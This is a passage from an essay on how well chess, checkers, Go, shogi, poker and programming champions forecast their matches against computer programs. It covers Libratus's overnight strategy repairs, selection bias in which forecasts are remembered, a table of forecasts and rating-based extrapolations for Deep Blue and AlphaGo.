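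The rest of the match removed the doubt. Libratus won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, about 1.76 million chips, and beat each of the four players. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* gives the statistical significance as 99.98%. If the sides had been equally good, luck would have produced such a margin about twice in 10,000 matches. The calculation assumes that the hands were independent and that neither side's strength changed. Neither assumption is quite true, but the result is far too strong for this to matter much. Kim lost the least, followed by McAulay. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, McAulay said afterwards that Libratus was tougher than he had expected, but he did not say how strong he had expected it to be.

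### Repairs by morning

Chou told Spice and Allen that the players' hopes faded because Libratus learned from them, and any weakness they found was gone by the next day. Libratus did improve overnight, although it did not learn the way a human opponent would.

Like Claudico, Libratus started from a strategy for a simplified game with a limited set of bet sizes. From the third betting round on, and sometimes earlier, it stopped rounding its opponents' bets to those sizes and instead worked out a new strategy for the rest of the hand after each bet, using the exact amount. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested this method on a smaller version of poker with three bet sizes. They left one size out of the program's simplified game and calculated how much a perfect opponent could win by using it. The program could lose 146.5 big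 blinds per 100 hands with the best rounding method, and 11.9 with the new one. The new method removed most of the weakness that Polk had considered Claudico's worst.

In the first two betting rounds, Libratus relied on its prepared strategy and still rounded most bets to a size in that strategy. The strategy included many bet sizes, so the rounding errors were small, but the professionals could look for gaps between the sizes. A third part of Libratus, which Brown and Sandholm called the self-improver, dealt with those gaps in the first round.

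Each day Libratus counted which first-round bet sizes the four players had used most and measured how far each was from the nearest size in its prepared strategy. It gave priority to common sizes that were far from any prepared one. Overnight, a supercomputer calculated responses to a few of them. If a calculation had settled on a good enough answer by morning, Libratus added it to its strategy. Sandholm told Fortune (2017) that these patches were "automatically glued into the main strategy".

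Libratus mostly used the humans' bets to decide which parts of its own strategy to improve, rather than to find mistakes in their play. Most of the improvements would have worked equally well against anyone. A program that tries to exploit a particular opponent has to depart from its safest strategy, which gives the opponent something to exploit in return. Libratus avoided most of that risk by improving its own strategy instead.

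This made "maximum exploitation" a poor plan. A player has to exploit a small weakness over many hands to profit from it, because luck hides the gain in the short run. But the more often the four players used an awkward bet size, the higher it rose on the list for repair. They also shared their discoveries in the evening, so all four were likely to use the same bets the next day, which pushed those bets further up the list.

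The players also had little time to study Libratus's habits, because it changed some of its bet sizes from one hand to the next. Kim said after the match that most people use one or two sizes where Libratus used "maybe 10 or 15", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Bot makes poker pros fold*. He added that before the match he had thought some of these bets made no sense in the situations where Libratus used them.

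The effect of the overnight repairs on the margin is harder to estimate. After the ninth day, Libratus won at about 18 big blinds per 100 hands, twice its earlier rate, as one would expect if the repairs were accumulating. But luck alone would produce a change that large about one time in four, and the humans were also getting tired. Libratus had been strong from the start. It led after each of the first three days, when it had had few nights for repairs, and it had beaten the Carnegie Mellon team's previous program by 6.3 big blinds per 100 hands in tests with no human bets to guide repairs. The repairs probably did more to stop the players from catching up than to put Libratus ahead.

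The players had some warning, because the university's announcement before the match mentioned that the supercomputer would keep calculating during the contest. But Claudico's computer had also kept working throughout the 2015 match, and the humans had won anyway. The announcement did not mention that this time the bets the players used most would determine what the computer worked on at night.

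## Forecasts that proved right and the risk of counting only the failures

Garry Kasparov in 1997 and Lee Sedol in 2016 both expected to win, and both lost. These two cases don't establish that champions underestimate machines more often than chance would explain, since people went looking for the two players' predictions because they lost. When a champion predicts a win and then wins, hardly anyone quotes the prediction again.

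The way people collect these cases favours forecasts that failed. The clearest example is Fan Hui's private match, which DeepMind announced only after AlphaGo had won it. If Fan had won as he expected, his forecast might never have become known.

The problem is worse here because the machines kept improving, so a champion who keeps playing them will eventually lose, however good the forecasts are. Suppose a champion plays a five-game match every year against a program that gains 100 rating points between matches. The champion starts 200 points ahead and always states the correct chance of winning, which is 91% before the first match, 75% before the second, 50% before the third and 25% before the fourth. There is still a 32% chance that the champion's first defeat comes in one of the first two matches, after a forecast of 75% or more. A historian who wrote only about first defeats would find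 that about a third of such champions had been confident and wrong.

There were also many contests besides the famous ones. The human team won all six Harvard Cups between 1989 and 1995. The scores in Müller and Schaeffer add up to 123½ points out of 177 for the grandmasters. Joel Benjamin won 14 games and drew five before he lost one in 1995. If grandmasters like him expected to win, they were usually right, but few people had reason to record those forecasts. Before the first cup, observers expected a close contest because Deep Thought and Hitech had recently done well. The grandmasters won 13½–2½, so the observers had overestimated the machines.

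Some confident forecasts of victory came true, including Levy's bets, Karpov's forecast in 1990 and Kasparov's before the 1996 match. Marion Tinsley, the world checkers champion, also made a confident statement before his first match against a computer.

### "I cannot lose": Marion Tinsley and Chinook

Tinsley was a retired mathematics professor and lay preacher who dominated checkers more completely than any champion has dominated chess or Go. In *Chinook*, Propp counts nine losses in more than a thousand tournament games over forty years. When Tinsley defended his title in 1989, he won nine games, drew 23 and lost none.

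In London in August 1992, Tinsley played Chinook, a program that Jonathan Schaeffer's team had built at the University of Alberta. He knew much more about it than Kasparov later knew about Deep Blue. Tinsley and Chinook had drawn all four of their games at the 1990 US championship and had since played a close exhibition match. Before the London match, Schaeffer told Tinsley about the program's new databases, which held the correct results for billions of endgame positions, and about a faster computer that let it search up to two moves further ahead. Tinsley asked whether the extra search would make Chinook stronger, and when Schaeffer said yes, Tinsley replied, "Good!"

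At the opening ceremony on 16 August, Tinsley said several times, "I cannot lose." Schaeffer also expected Tinsley to win. He recalled that he had predicted a score of 4–0 or 5–1 and had privately feared worse.

Tinsley won the match 4–2 with 33 draws, according to the University of Alberta's *1992 Man vs. Machine World Championship*. His forecast was right, but the score overstates his advantage. Müller and Schaeffer report that Chinook forfeited one game because of a technical fault and lost the last game in an all-out attempt to win. The other four decisive games were split two each. Even without these details, 4–2 is weak evidence that Tinsley was stronger. If each side had been equally likely to win any decisive game, he would still have won at least four of the six about 34% of the time.

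Tinsley's "I cannot lose" may have expressed an obligation, like Karpov's "I must win", rather than a forecast. He described himself to Propp as an insecure person who hated to lose. If he meant that he would not lose a single game, he was wrong, because he lost two in two weeks.

Tinsley's best-known remark about Chinook is even less useful as a forecast. Sports Illustrated's *A Checkered Career* (1992) quotes him as saying that his programmer, "God," was better than the computer's. The magazine printed this four months after the match, and Schaeffer's account has him saying something similar during the match. By then he had already seen how Chinook played.

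Before the rematch in Boston in August 1994, Tinsley and Schaeffer both predicted a close match. Tinsley, then 67, was worried because Chinook had a record of every game he had ever played, and its team had analyzed many of them to work out the reasons for his moves. He suspected, correctly, that the team had prepared traps in the opening. He also feared that the program would wear him down, since the four games played each day could take ten hours. During the match he said it was "like playing a library", according to the Deseret News article *Champion vs. Machine in Checkers*.

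The first six games were draws, though Chinook came close to winning the second. According to the University of Alberta, Tinsley resigned the match and his title on 18 August, citing his health, after a bad night and a day of hospital tests that found nothing wrong. Until then the match had been as close as he predicted, but he had not said who would win.

Tinsley lowered his expectations between his two matches against Chinook, with good reason. He had played 38 games against it in London, which gave him far more evidence than Kasparov got from six games against Deep Blue in 1996. Kasparov had also won his match more comfortably, so he had less cause for alarm.

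### Players who expected machines to succeed

Bobby Fischer's 1968 answer, that a computer could eventually become champion, was right if beating the champion counts as becoming one, but he had little evidence for it. Winter reprints the full answer, in which Fischer says that he has never played a computer and shows a game won by the program MacHack. He thought MacHack's human opponent played so badly that the game was "a disgrace to the human race". His comparison with the moon landing was also weak evidence, because nobody had landed there yet.

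Fischer's forecast was also safe because he gave no date, so events could confirm it but not refute it. The same is true of Levy's 1979 forecast of a computer champion and Jason Les's 2015 forecast that machines would "eventually crush us". These forecasts show that some leading players accepted that machines would overtake them, but not that they could tell when.

Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world chess champion, was too optimistic about his own laboratory's chess program. In 1994 he told an interviewer that he hoped it would be ready in a few months. Most programs examined millions of positions, but his was supposed to examine only 20 or 30, as a master would. When he died in May 1995, no such program was competing. In the same interview, he said that once computers could analyze well, nobody would publish chess analysis without consulting one. He was right, although people came to consult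 the kind of brute-force programs he rejected.

### Asking players before anyone knows who will lose

One way to avoid the selection problem is to ask a group of players for forecasts and keep all the answers. The Moscow television discussion of 1963 is a small example. The producers picked three grandmasters long before anyone could know who would be right, and the *British Chess Magazine* printed all three opinions that April.

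David Bronstein's prediction of separate championships was the most accurate. The world champion in 2000 was still a man because chess organizers did not let programs compete for the human title. Yuri Averbakh thought a machine would have many advantages over people, but his date was ten years too late. Vasily Smyslov was wrong. So two of the three expected too little of machines and none expected too much, but a panel of three is too small to show what grandmasters in general believed.

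A survey of professional players of shogi, or Japanese chess, should be better evidence. Shogi players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, which gives the game more possible moves than chess and makes it harder for computers. In the 1996 Shogi Yearbook, professionals reportedly predicted when a computer would beat them. Yoshiharu Habu, the leading player of the time, is said to have named 2015, while others said it would never happen.

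Habu's forecast of 2015, made about twenty years ahead, looks remarkably good. In April 2013, Hiroyuki Miura became the first active player from the top class of the professional league to lose to a program. The holder of the Meijin title, one of the most prestigious in shogi, lost twice in April and May 2017. Habu was off by two years whichever of these is used as the standard.

The 2017 defeats are hard to blame on the match conditions, which the professional Kazuki Kimura described in a lecture on artificial intelligence (Kimura, in *人工知能について思うこと*). Each side had five hours, then a minute per move. The organizers chose five hours because they thought three would be too short and six would tire the human player. Kimura thought this was enough time for a person to play at full strength.

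People repeat Habu's date from the survey because it was so accurate, and the "never" answers because they were so wrong. Answers such as "2008" or "2030" make a duller story, so people leave them out. Quoting only the extremes brings back the selection problem that the yearbook had avoided by asking everyone in advance. Without the full set of answers, readers can tell that professionals disagreed widely, but not how many underestimated machines.

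### Programming contests in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, the Polish competitive programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, faced a custom OpenAI model in the heuristic final of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. In a heuristic contest, programmers look for the best solution they can find to a problem too hard to solve perfectly. Dębiak won the ten-hour contest by about 9.5%, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025).

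After the 2025 final, he wrote, "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)." The remark came too late to count as a forecast of that match, but "for now" implied that he expected the human lead to end. Machines won the later contests, so that forecast was correct, though vague.

The lead did not last long. An agent built by the Japanese company Sakana AI then won a regular AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 human participants. At the 2026 World Tour Finals, OpenAI's system won both the heuristic contest and the algorithm contest, in which programmers look for exact solutions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* reports that the system solved all five algorithm problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. That year an AI system also scored 535.4 out of 600 points at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a competition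 for school students, where the best human contestant scored 498.27 (Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*).

No finalist is known to have made a forecast before either AtCoder final. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the organizers offered a "Humanity Prevails Award" of 600,000 yen in 2026 to anyone who could beat the AI and finish first, but the prize is little evidence of what the competitors expected. After losing, Dębiak estimated that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's heuristic score. There is no evidence that the finalists had been as confident as Lee Sedol was before he lost.

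### Counting the cases

In eight cases in this history, a player expected to win a particular match or series and then played it. Five forecasts were right: Levy's two bets, Karpov in 1990, Tinsley in 1992 and Kasparov in 1996. Three were wrong: Kasparov in 1997, Fan Hui in 2015 and Lee Sedol in 2016.

Few of these players said how sure they were, but we can ask what level of confidence would fit the record. If all eight had been 90% sure and well calibrated, the chance of three or more failures would be about 4%. If they had been 75% sure, it would be 32%. But the failures are probably overrepresented. Adding 22 forgotten forecasts that came true would raise the success rate to 90%, and grandmasters had 177 games in the Harvard Cup alone in which to make them.

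All five successful predictions came before 1997, and all three failed ones came in 1997 or later. A player who predicted victory every time, without looking at the machine, would have produced the same record, so the five successes don't show that champions could judge machines well. Better evidence would be a player who stopped predicting victory at the right time, as Levy did before he lost in 1989, and as Tinsley arguably did in 1994.

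Forecasts about the future of machines in general seem more one-sided, partly because of the form they took. A forecast of "never" or "not before 2000" can fail only if machines improve faster than expected. A fairer test uses forecasts that could have missed in either direction, and there are nine of these if Habu's reported answer counts. Four underestimated progress (Averbakh's in 1963, Larsen's in 1993, Kasparov's in March 1996 and Lee's in February 2016), and Botvinnik's overestimated it. The other four were about right (Levy's for microcomputers, Kasparov's in October 1989, Habu's, and Ke Jie's in March 2016).

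If the two kinds of error were equally likely, at least four out of five forecasts would be too slow about 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a general bias. But players also said "never" and "not before 2000", while nobody in the table made the opposite bold claim, that a machine would be champion by some early date. Selection explains this less easily, because a failed prediction of a computer champion by 1980 would have been just as embarrassing to quote.

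The table lists leading players' forecasts in date order. "Later account" means the evidence for the forecast dates from after the result.

| Date | Player | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | Averbakh | Machines can compete with grandmasters in about 35 years | Happened ten years sooner |
| 1963 | Bronstein | Separate championships for people and machines by 2000 | Right |
| 1963 | Smyslov | No machine can play better than a man | Wrong |
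| 1968 | Fischer | A computer can eventually become champion | Right, if beating the champion counts |
| 1968 | Levy | No program beats him by August 1978 | Right |
| 1973 | Levy | He would still win with ten more years | Right, but untested after 1984 |
| 1973 | Levy | No program is an International Master before 2000, and an electronic champion is science fiction | Both wrong |
| 1974 | Levy | The CHAOS team cannot master a rook ending in a year | Right |
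| 1977 | Levy | A similar bet with Arlazarov | Wrong |
| 1979 | Levy | No program beats him for five years | Right |
| 1979 | Levy | A computer will be champion in due course | Right |
| About 1984 | Levy | A microcomputer can beat the top machines of the day in five to eight years | About right, at the early end |
| January 1988 | Kasparov | No computer beats a grandmaster before 2000 | Wrong within a year |
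| 1989 | Kasparov | No machine will ever beat him | Wrong |
| 1989 | Levy | No machine beats the world champion within three years | Right |
| October 1989 | Kasparov | Machines can beat strong grandmasters in two or three years | About right |
| December 1989 | Levy | He will lose to Deep Thought (later account) | Right, lost 0–4 |
| February 1990 | Karpov | He should beat Deep Thought | Right |
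| August 1992 | Tinsley | "I cannot lose" | Won 4–2 with 33 draws |
| 1993 | Larsen | No machine beats Kasparov in 1994, but perhaps in twenty years | Right about 1994, but it took only four years |
| 1994 | Botvinnik | His own program will be ready in a few months | Not in competition when he died in 1995 |
| August 1994 | Tinsley | A close match | Six draws, then he withdrew |
| 1995 | Kasparov | He can beat any machine at standard length | Right in 1996, wrong in 1997 |
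| 1996 | Habu | Computers beat shogi professionals in 2015 (as reported) | About right |
| 1996 | Other shogi professionals | Never (as reported) | Wrong |
| March 1996 | Kasparov | He has "a few years left" | Lost after about fourteen months |
| 1996 and 1997 | Kramnik | Kasparov will win both matches (later account) | Right, then wrong |
| May 1997 | Kasparov | He will beat Deep Blue (later account) | Lost 2½–3½ |
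| 2015 | Les | Computers will "eventually crush us" | Right within two years |
| October 2015 | Fan Hui | He will beat AlphaGo (later account) | Lost 0–5 |
| Early 2016 | Ke Jie | Lee will beat AlphaGo | Wrong |
| February 2016 | Lee Sedol | He will win 5–0 or 4–1 | Lost 1–4 |
| February 2016 | Lee Sedol | Results will be hard to guess in a year or two | Lost the next month |
| 8 March 2016 | Lee Sedol | He will win, but probably not 5–0 | Lost 1–4 |
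| 8 March 2016 | Lee Sedol | Machines will eventually defeat human players | Right |
| 9 March 2016 | Lee Sedol | 50–50, after losing the first game | Lost 1–4 |
| 10 March 2016 | Ke Jie | He has a 60% chance against AlphaGo | Lost 0–3 to a later version |
| 10 March 2016 | Ke Jie | AlphaGo will beat everyone in a few years or even months | Right after about ten months |
| January 2017 | Les | The match with Libratus is hard to predict | The professionals lost clearly |
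| January 2017 | Polk | Libratus is unlikely to have improved enough to win | Wrong |
| July 2025 | Dębiak | Humans are ahead "for now" | Right, as OpenAI won both finals in 2026 |

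## Comparing the champions with other forecasters and with the ratings

Programmers, journalists and bettors also forecast the champions' matches. If they did no better, the champions' mistakes don't need an explanation specific to champions. Published results also allow rough forecasts that are unaffected by pride or publicity.

### Other people's forecasts of the same matches

Experts' forecasts for Kasparov's first match against Deep Blue, in February 1996, ranged from 4–2 for the machine to 6–0 for Kasparov, according to Chabris in *The Last Human Champion*, who adds that nobody knew how strong Deep Blue was. David Levy reportedly told *Popular Science* that Kasparov could win 6–0 if he wanted to, and said he would stake his life on it, but Kasparov lost the first game.

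Levy's 6–0 forecast in effect predicted that Deep Blue would be no stronger than Deep Thought had been six years earlier, although Deep Blue examined more than a hundred times as many positions a second. Even if no games are drawn, a player has an even chance of winning 6–0 only if he wins 89% of the time, which takes a lead of about 365 rating points. In 1990 Hsu and colleagues gave Deep Thought a US rating of 2552 and implied that Kasparov's record was about 2900 on the same scale. A player 365 points below Kasparov would be rated 2535, slightly lower than Deep Thought.

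Raymond Keene correctly predicted that Kasparov would win the 1996 match 4–2. He predicted the same score for the 1997 rematch and was wrong. Keene (1997) argued in *Mind-bending* that the machine had improved, but that Kasparov had learned how computers "think" and that computers still planned badly. Naming the right score once is weak evidence of skill, as Elo's remark about the Fischer–Spassky match suggests.

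By 1997 there was less disagreement. Schaeffer and Plaat recalled that most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* describes the experts as unanimous, with one predicting a clean sweep, but it gets the date of the first game wrong. Before the match, a scientist named Levinson told UC Santa Cruz that a Deep Blue victory would be "mind-blowing". He leaned towards Kasparov, partly because he thought Kasparov wouldn't underestimate the machine.

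The experts had become more confident but had learned little about the machine Kasparov was about to play, since the six games of 1996 were against its previous version. A forecast of four points or more meant that Kasparov would do at least as well as he had the year before, so it did not allow for the machine having improved relative to him.

IBM's team had private evidence of the machine's strength before the 1996 match. According to Chabris, three American grandmasters had each played a secret two-game match against a prototype, and only Joel Benjamin won his. Team member Murray Campbell told Scientific American that he had gone into the 1996 match with a strong feeling that Deep Blue would be as good as Kasparov. He said this three weeks after Deep Blue lost 4–2. The loss doesn't refute his view, because if the players were equal and drew half their games, the machine would score two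 points or fewer about 19% of the time.

The same team had also been realistic about its chances in 1990. Müller and Schaeffer quote Feng-hsiung Hsu's prediction that Karpov would reach a winning endgame against Deep Thought and that Hsu would resign for the machine between moves 40 and 60; he resigned on move 65.

Hsu and his colleagues were much worse at predicting dates. They thought the machine they planned for 1992 would play at a rating of 3400 and might beat the champion that year. Kasparov replied privately that such a machine might defeat ordinary grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me!" In 1997 he lost to a machine much slower than the one they had planned.

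In 1996 Campbell said that readers had misinterpreted a graph in the 1990 article, and that the team had worded its forecast carefully. He was partly right, because the article made the 3400 rating conditional on a past trend continuing. But it also said outright that the team believed the machine would prevail. Machines won later than the developers had predicted and earlier than Kasparov and Larsen had.

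The Korean public was less sure of Lee Sedol in 2016 than chess experts had been of Kasparov in 1997. In a Korea Press Foundation poll reported by Cuthbertson, 56.3% of 1,038 people expected Lee to beat AlphaGo, with a margin of error of about three percentage points if the sample was random. In the Go forum's poll, 71% had picked Lee. Forum members knew the game better, and they may have been more confident in him because they had spent years watching Go programs lose. But they volunteered their votes, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

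Among professionals, Ke Jie expected Lee to win 5–0, and Yoo Changhyuk expected Lee to win easily if AlphaGo was still at its October level. Demis Hassabis said he was "confident" that AlphaGo would win. He was right, but he gave no score or probability, and a developer would probably have said the same even if he were less sure.

According to Spice, Tuomas Sandholm said on the first day of the poker match that international betting sites were offering odds of between 4-to-1 and 5-to-1 against Libratus. A bet on Libratus needed a 20% chance of winning to break even at 4-to-1, and about 17% at 5-to-1. The bookmakers' own estimate was probably a little lower, because the odds they offer include a margin.

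Shortly before playing Libratus, Jason Les called the result hard to predict. If he meant the chances were roughly even, he gave the program more than twice the chance the betting market did.

### When would a machine beat the champion?

The largest set of forecasts about chess comes from a survey at the 1989 world computer championship in Edmonton, in which 43 computer scientists and strong players predicted when a program would be able to defeat the human world champion. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an internet discussion, summarizes the answers published by Levy and his co-author Monty Newborn. The median answer was about 2000, three years too late. The mean was 2005, excluding anyone who answered "never".

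Individual answers varied much more. Hsu said 1994, and Larry Kaufman, who later co-wrote the program Socrates, said 1995. Levy said 2014, and David Cahlander said never. The group's median was more accurate than Kasparov's "never" of the same year or Larsen's later guess of perhaps twenty years from 1993. Averaging many opinions helps when some people guess too early and others too late, but an interview with a champion gives only one person's guess.

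Levy had already made a more accurate forecast than the one he gave in the survey. In 1986 he plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1967 to 1985 and extended the trend, which reached the world champion's level in 1994, three years before a computer beat the champion in a match. He apparently didn't trust this trend when he answered the survey, and his answer was seventeen years too late.

Forecasts also did not necessarily improve as Deep Blue's victory came closer. In the 1993 discussion, seven people gave a date or said "never". Their median was 2008, eleven years late, even though they made their forecasts four years after the people in Edmonton did. One of the seven, Robert Hyatt, the author of Cray Blitz, had said 2000 in the survey but now said between 2010 and 2020.

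Hyatt had spent a couple of years on one problem, the passed pawn with no neighbouring pawns to protect it. Such a pawn can win a game or become a fatal weakness. He could usually tell which, but his program couldn't search far enough ahead to find out. He concluded that programs needed better knowledge before they could beat Kasparov. He was right that knowledge mattered, but he seems to have judged the whole field's progress by a difficulty in his own program. People may also have been discouraged in 1993 because IBM's machine was delayed past the date its builders had hoped for.

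Another participant, Paul Rubin, also said "never", but because he thought a champion who had lost one game to a machine would have no reason to agree to a match. Abhay Thorat answered that the champion would play for money, "lots & lots of it". Kasparov lost a game in 1996 and then played for a prize fund of $1.1 million.

In 1985 Steven Edwards bet $50 that a program would reach a US rating of 2400 by the end of 1990, and he won with about a year to spare. He then bet double or nothing that a program would equal the world champion's rating or beat the champion in a match by the end of 1995. He lost that bet, as Deep Blue's victory came a little over sixteen months after the deadline.

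Whether a forecast was accurate also depends on what counts as computers beating humans. In February 1996, Tony Marsland, president of the International Computer Chess Association, told The Canadian Encyclopedia that only the world's best twenty or so players could still compete with computers. He thought computers would be able to beat anyone in five to ten years. That was at least four years late for a match victory over the champion, but about right for when machines became clearly stronger than everyone.

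In *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, written after Kasparov's defeat, Levy (1997) reviewed two decades of such predictions to see who had come closest. He compared them with two extrapolations, one from the number of positions examined per second and the other from the yearly improvement in ratings. He concluded that Deep Blue belonged in the world's top four, with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, but did not infer from its one-point victory that it was the strongest of the four.

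### Extending the line

The figures that Hsu and colleagues published in 1990 allow both kinds of extrapolation. For the yearly one, programs passed a rating of 2000 in 1979 and Deep Thought had reached 2552 by the summer of 1990, a gain of about 50 points a year. At that rate, a machine would gain the remaining 348 points and reach Kasparov's 2900 in 1997. Starting from Deep Thought's recent results, which were slightly above 2600, gives 1996.

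The agreement with the actual date is partly luck. A small change in the starting point moves the predicted date by a year or more, and Levy's longer series had given 1994. But all these trend lines reached the champion's rating in the mid-1990s, while many forecasters were still predicting 2010 or never.

The speed version was less accurate. By the builders' figures, each extra ply added 200 points and took six times the work. A machine would therefore need one and a half extra plies to gain 300 points on Deep Thought and equal Kasparov, which meant examining about 11 million positions a second. Deep Blue examined about 100 million in 1996, so it should have been almost 250 points stronger than Kasparov, but he beat it 4–2.

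The rule had worked for the weaker programs of the 1970s, but extra speed apparently brought smaller gains at the top level of play. If Deep Blue was 120 points below Kasparov in 1996, as the match score suggests, each extra ply since 1990 had added only about 66 points. This figure is rough because it depends on six games and attributes all of the machine's improvement to speed.

People who distrusted straight-line projections of ratings therefore had a reasonable argument, but they kept applying it too early. The sceptics Campbell recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006) also projected the programs' progress, but only up to a limit, which they raised each time programs passed it.

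These forecasters accepted each improvement after it happened but didn't question the reasoning that had failed to predict it. Even if progress had to slow down eventually, that was no reason to expect it to slow at 2200 or 2400, ratings that stood out only because programs had nearly reached them. In a 1992 exchange reprinted by Müller and Schaeffer, Richard Greenblatt, who wrote the early program Mac Hack, said he saw no reason for progress to stop at any particular level.

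By 2005, Campbell thought the yearly gains had shrunk, though ratings were still rising. He regarded Deep Blue as an outlier because its special hardware made it several years ahead of ordinary computers in speed. So the extrapolation to 1997 came true partly because IBM paid for such a machine. Without it, a champion might not have lost a match for several more years.

Tournament results also gave little sign that the machines were nearing a limit. At the yearly Aegon tournament in The Hague, people beat the computers 53–43 in 1988. The computers first won in 1993, by 98½ to 93½, then tied a stronger human team in 1994 and won each of the next three years. The line-ups changed too much for exact comparison, but stronger human opposition would have made the machines' progress look slower than it was.

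### What the 1996 score implied for 1997

Forecasting Kasparov's rematch required two estimates: how far ahead he had been in 1996 and how much Deep Blue had improved since. A score of 4–2 corresponds to a lead of 120 points. The team had 15 months between the matches and doubled the machine's speed, as the University of Alberta's *Murray Campbell and Kasparov's blue day* confirms. Using the old rule of 200 points for each sixfold increase in speed, Kasparov's remaining lead was

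120 − 200 × log 2 / log 6 = 120 − 77 = 43 points

A player with a 43-point rating lead should average 0.56 points a game, or 3.4 points out of six. If equal players draw half their games, as assumed earlier for the 1997 match, Kasparov would win about 56% of the time, tie 21% and lose 23%. He would have a one-in-three chance of scoring at least the four points that most experts expected.

But most experts thought the last five games of 1996 were a better guide than all six, because Kasparov had been surprised in the first and then worked out how to play against the computer. He scored four points in those five games, which corresponds to a lead of about 241 rating points. Subtracting 77 for the computer's extra speed leaves a lead of 163 and an expected score of 4.3 out of six. His chance of losing the match falls to 3%.

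Leaving out one game accounts for the entire difference between a 23% chance of losing and a 3% chance. There was a good reason to discount that game, since Kasparov changed his approach afterwards. But he lost it to a machine that IBM had only just got running, and IBM then had more than a year to correct the weaknesses he had found. A forecaster who assumes Kasparov learned from the first match should assume IBM did too.

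The estimated value of speed matters less, but a lower estimate also favours Kasparov. If each extra ply is worth 66 rating points instead of 200, doubling the computer's speed adds about 25 points, and his expected score is 3.8 out of six.

A larger increase in speed would have reversed the forecast. In July 1996, Chabris reported that Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, thought the team could make it up to five times faster. At 200 rating points a ply, that would have put the machine 59 points ahead. Keene believed it was examining a billion positions a second, five times IBM's figure for 1997 and ten times its speed in 1996. By the same rule, that speed would have put it 137 rating points ahead, and Kasparov would have expected to score only 1.9 in the match. Keene still predicted that he would score four, so he must have thought extra speed made very little difference.

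| Basis for the 1997 forecast | Kasparov's lead in points | Expected score out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Same as 1996, with no allowance for improvement | 120 | 4.0 |
| All of 1996, speed doubled, 200 points a ply | 43 | 3.4 |
| Last five games of 1996, speed doubled, 200 points a ply | 163 | 4.3 |
| All of 1996, speed doubled, 66 points a ply | 95 | 3.8 |
| All of 1996, five times the speed, 200 points a ply | −59 | 2.5 |
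| Actual result | −58 | 2.5 |

These figures are imprecise because six games are so few that luck could easily produce a 4–2 score for a player whose true lead was anywhere from about 20 to 245 points. The calculations also leave out the work Benjamin and other grandmasters did on Deep Blue's chess knowledge, because outsiders couldn't measure it. The machine did about 100 points better than the 43-point forecast, but luck typically shifts the result of a six-game match by that much, so the score alone doesn't show how much their work helped.

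A forecaster could also start from the results of programs sold in shops. Microcomputers scored 12½ out of 36 against grandmasters in the 1995 Harvard Cup, which puts them about 110 rating points below their opponents. If those opponents were all about as strong as Benjamin, who was rated 2570, the programs played at about 2460, and Kasparov at 2820 could expect to score 5.3 points out of six against one of them. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Kasparov had refused to believe that Deep Blue was much better than such programs. If he did think that, he was ignoring his own result from the year before, when he scored four points out of six. A player with a 360-point lead would score four or fewer less than 4% of the time.

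Kasparov was therefore right to think himself the favourite on the public evidence, but it did not justify treating defeat as a remote possibility unless he had a strong reason to think the first match had helped him more than it had helped the machine.

### AlphaGo's rating in October and in March

In Go, a forecast based on ratings would have been even more confident than Lee Sedol's. DeepMind later rated the October 2015 version of AlphaGo at 3,144, while an unofficial list of professional players rated Lee at about 3,520. The 376-point difference implies an expected score for Lee of 0.90 per game and a 91% chance that he would win 5–0 or 4–1.

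The October figure is consistent with the results against Fan Hui. Fan's rating was about 2,900, and adding the 240-point lead implied by their ten games puts AlphaGo at about 3,140. Ten games are a small sample, though, and AlphaGo could easily have been another 200 points stronger. Against an October version that strong, Lee would still have had a 59% chance of winning by one of the two scores he predicted.

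Lee's forecast was reasonable for a match against the program whose games he had studied, but the version he played was much stronger. DeepMind later rated that version at 3,739, which is 219 points above Lee. A player rated that far below an opponent has an 8% chance of winning a five-game match, and the most likely score is a 4–1 loss.

This second calculation shows how much depended on the five months between the two versions. On these ratings AlphaGo gained 595 points in that time, when 376 would have been enough to equal Lee's rating. The calculation should not be counted as a successful prediction, because DeepMind used the Seoul result to help fix its ratings on a human scale, so the March figure was bound to fit the match fairly well. Nobody outside the company had that figure in February 2016 either.

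At the chess rate of 50 points a year, a program gains about 20 points in five months, which would have left Lee an overwhelming favourite. Extending a trend line had worked in chess because programs improved at a fairly steady rate for decades. But AlphaGo was a new kind of program, and its one published set of results against a professional was not enough to establish a trend.

A better forecast would have allowed for uncertainty about how much AlphaGo had improved. Suppose someone in February thought it equally likely that AlphaGo hadn't improved at all and that it had gained 595 points. Lee's chance of winning the match would be 99% in the first case and 8% in the second, or about 53% overall. The Korean poll's figure of 56% happens to be close to this, but it is the share of people who picked Lee, and each of them could have been nearly certain.

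### From Claudico to Libratus

Heads-up poker had no established rating scale that linked professionals and programs, so the comparison has to use win rates. Professionals beat Claudico by 9.2 big blinds per 100 hands in 2015, and Libratus beat a different team by 14.7 in 2017, a swing of about 24 in 20 months. Luck in the two matches would typically change that figure by about 6, so it can't account for the whole swing.

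The change of team might account for some of the improvement. Bjorn Li and Doug Polk together won more than the whole human margin against Claudico, and neither played in 2017. The two who returned, Les and Dong Kim, had together lost 9,991 chips to Claudico over 40,000 hands, or about a quarter of a big blind per 100 hands. Individual totals are noisy, but these suggest that the 2017 team may have done little better than break even against Claudico. If so, the improvement was closer to 14 big blinds per 100 hands than to 24.

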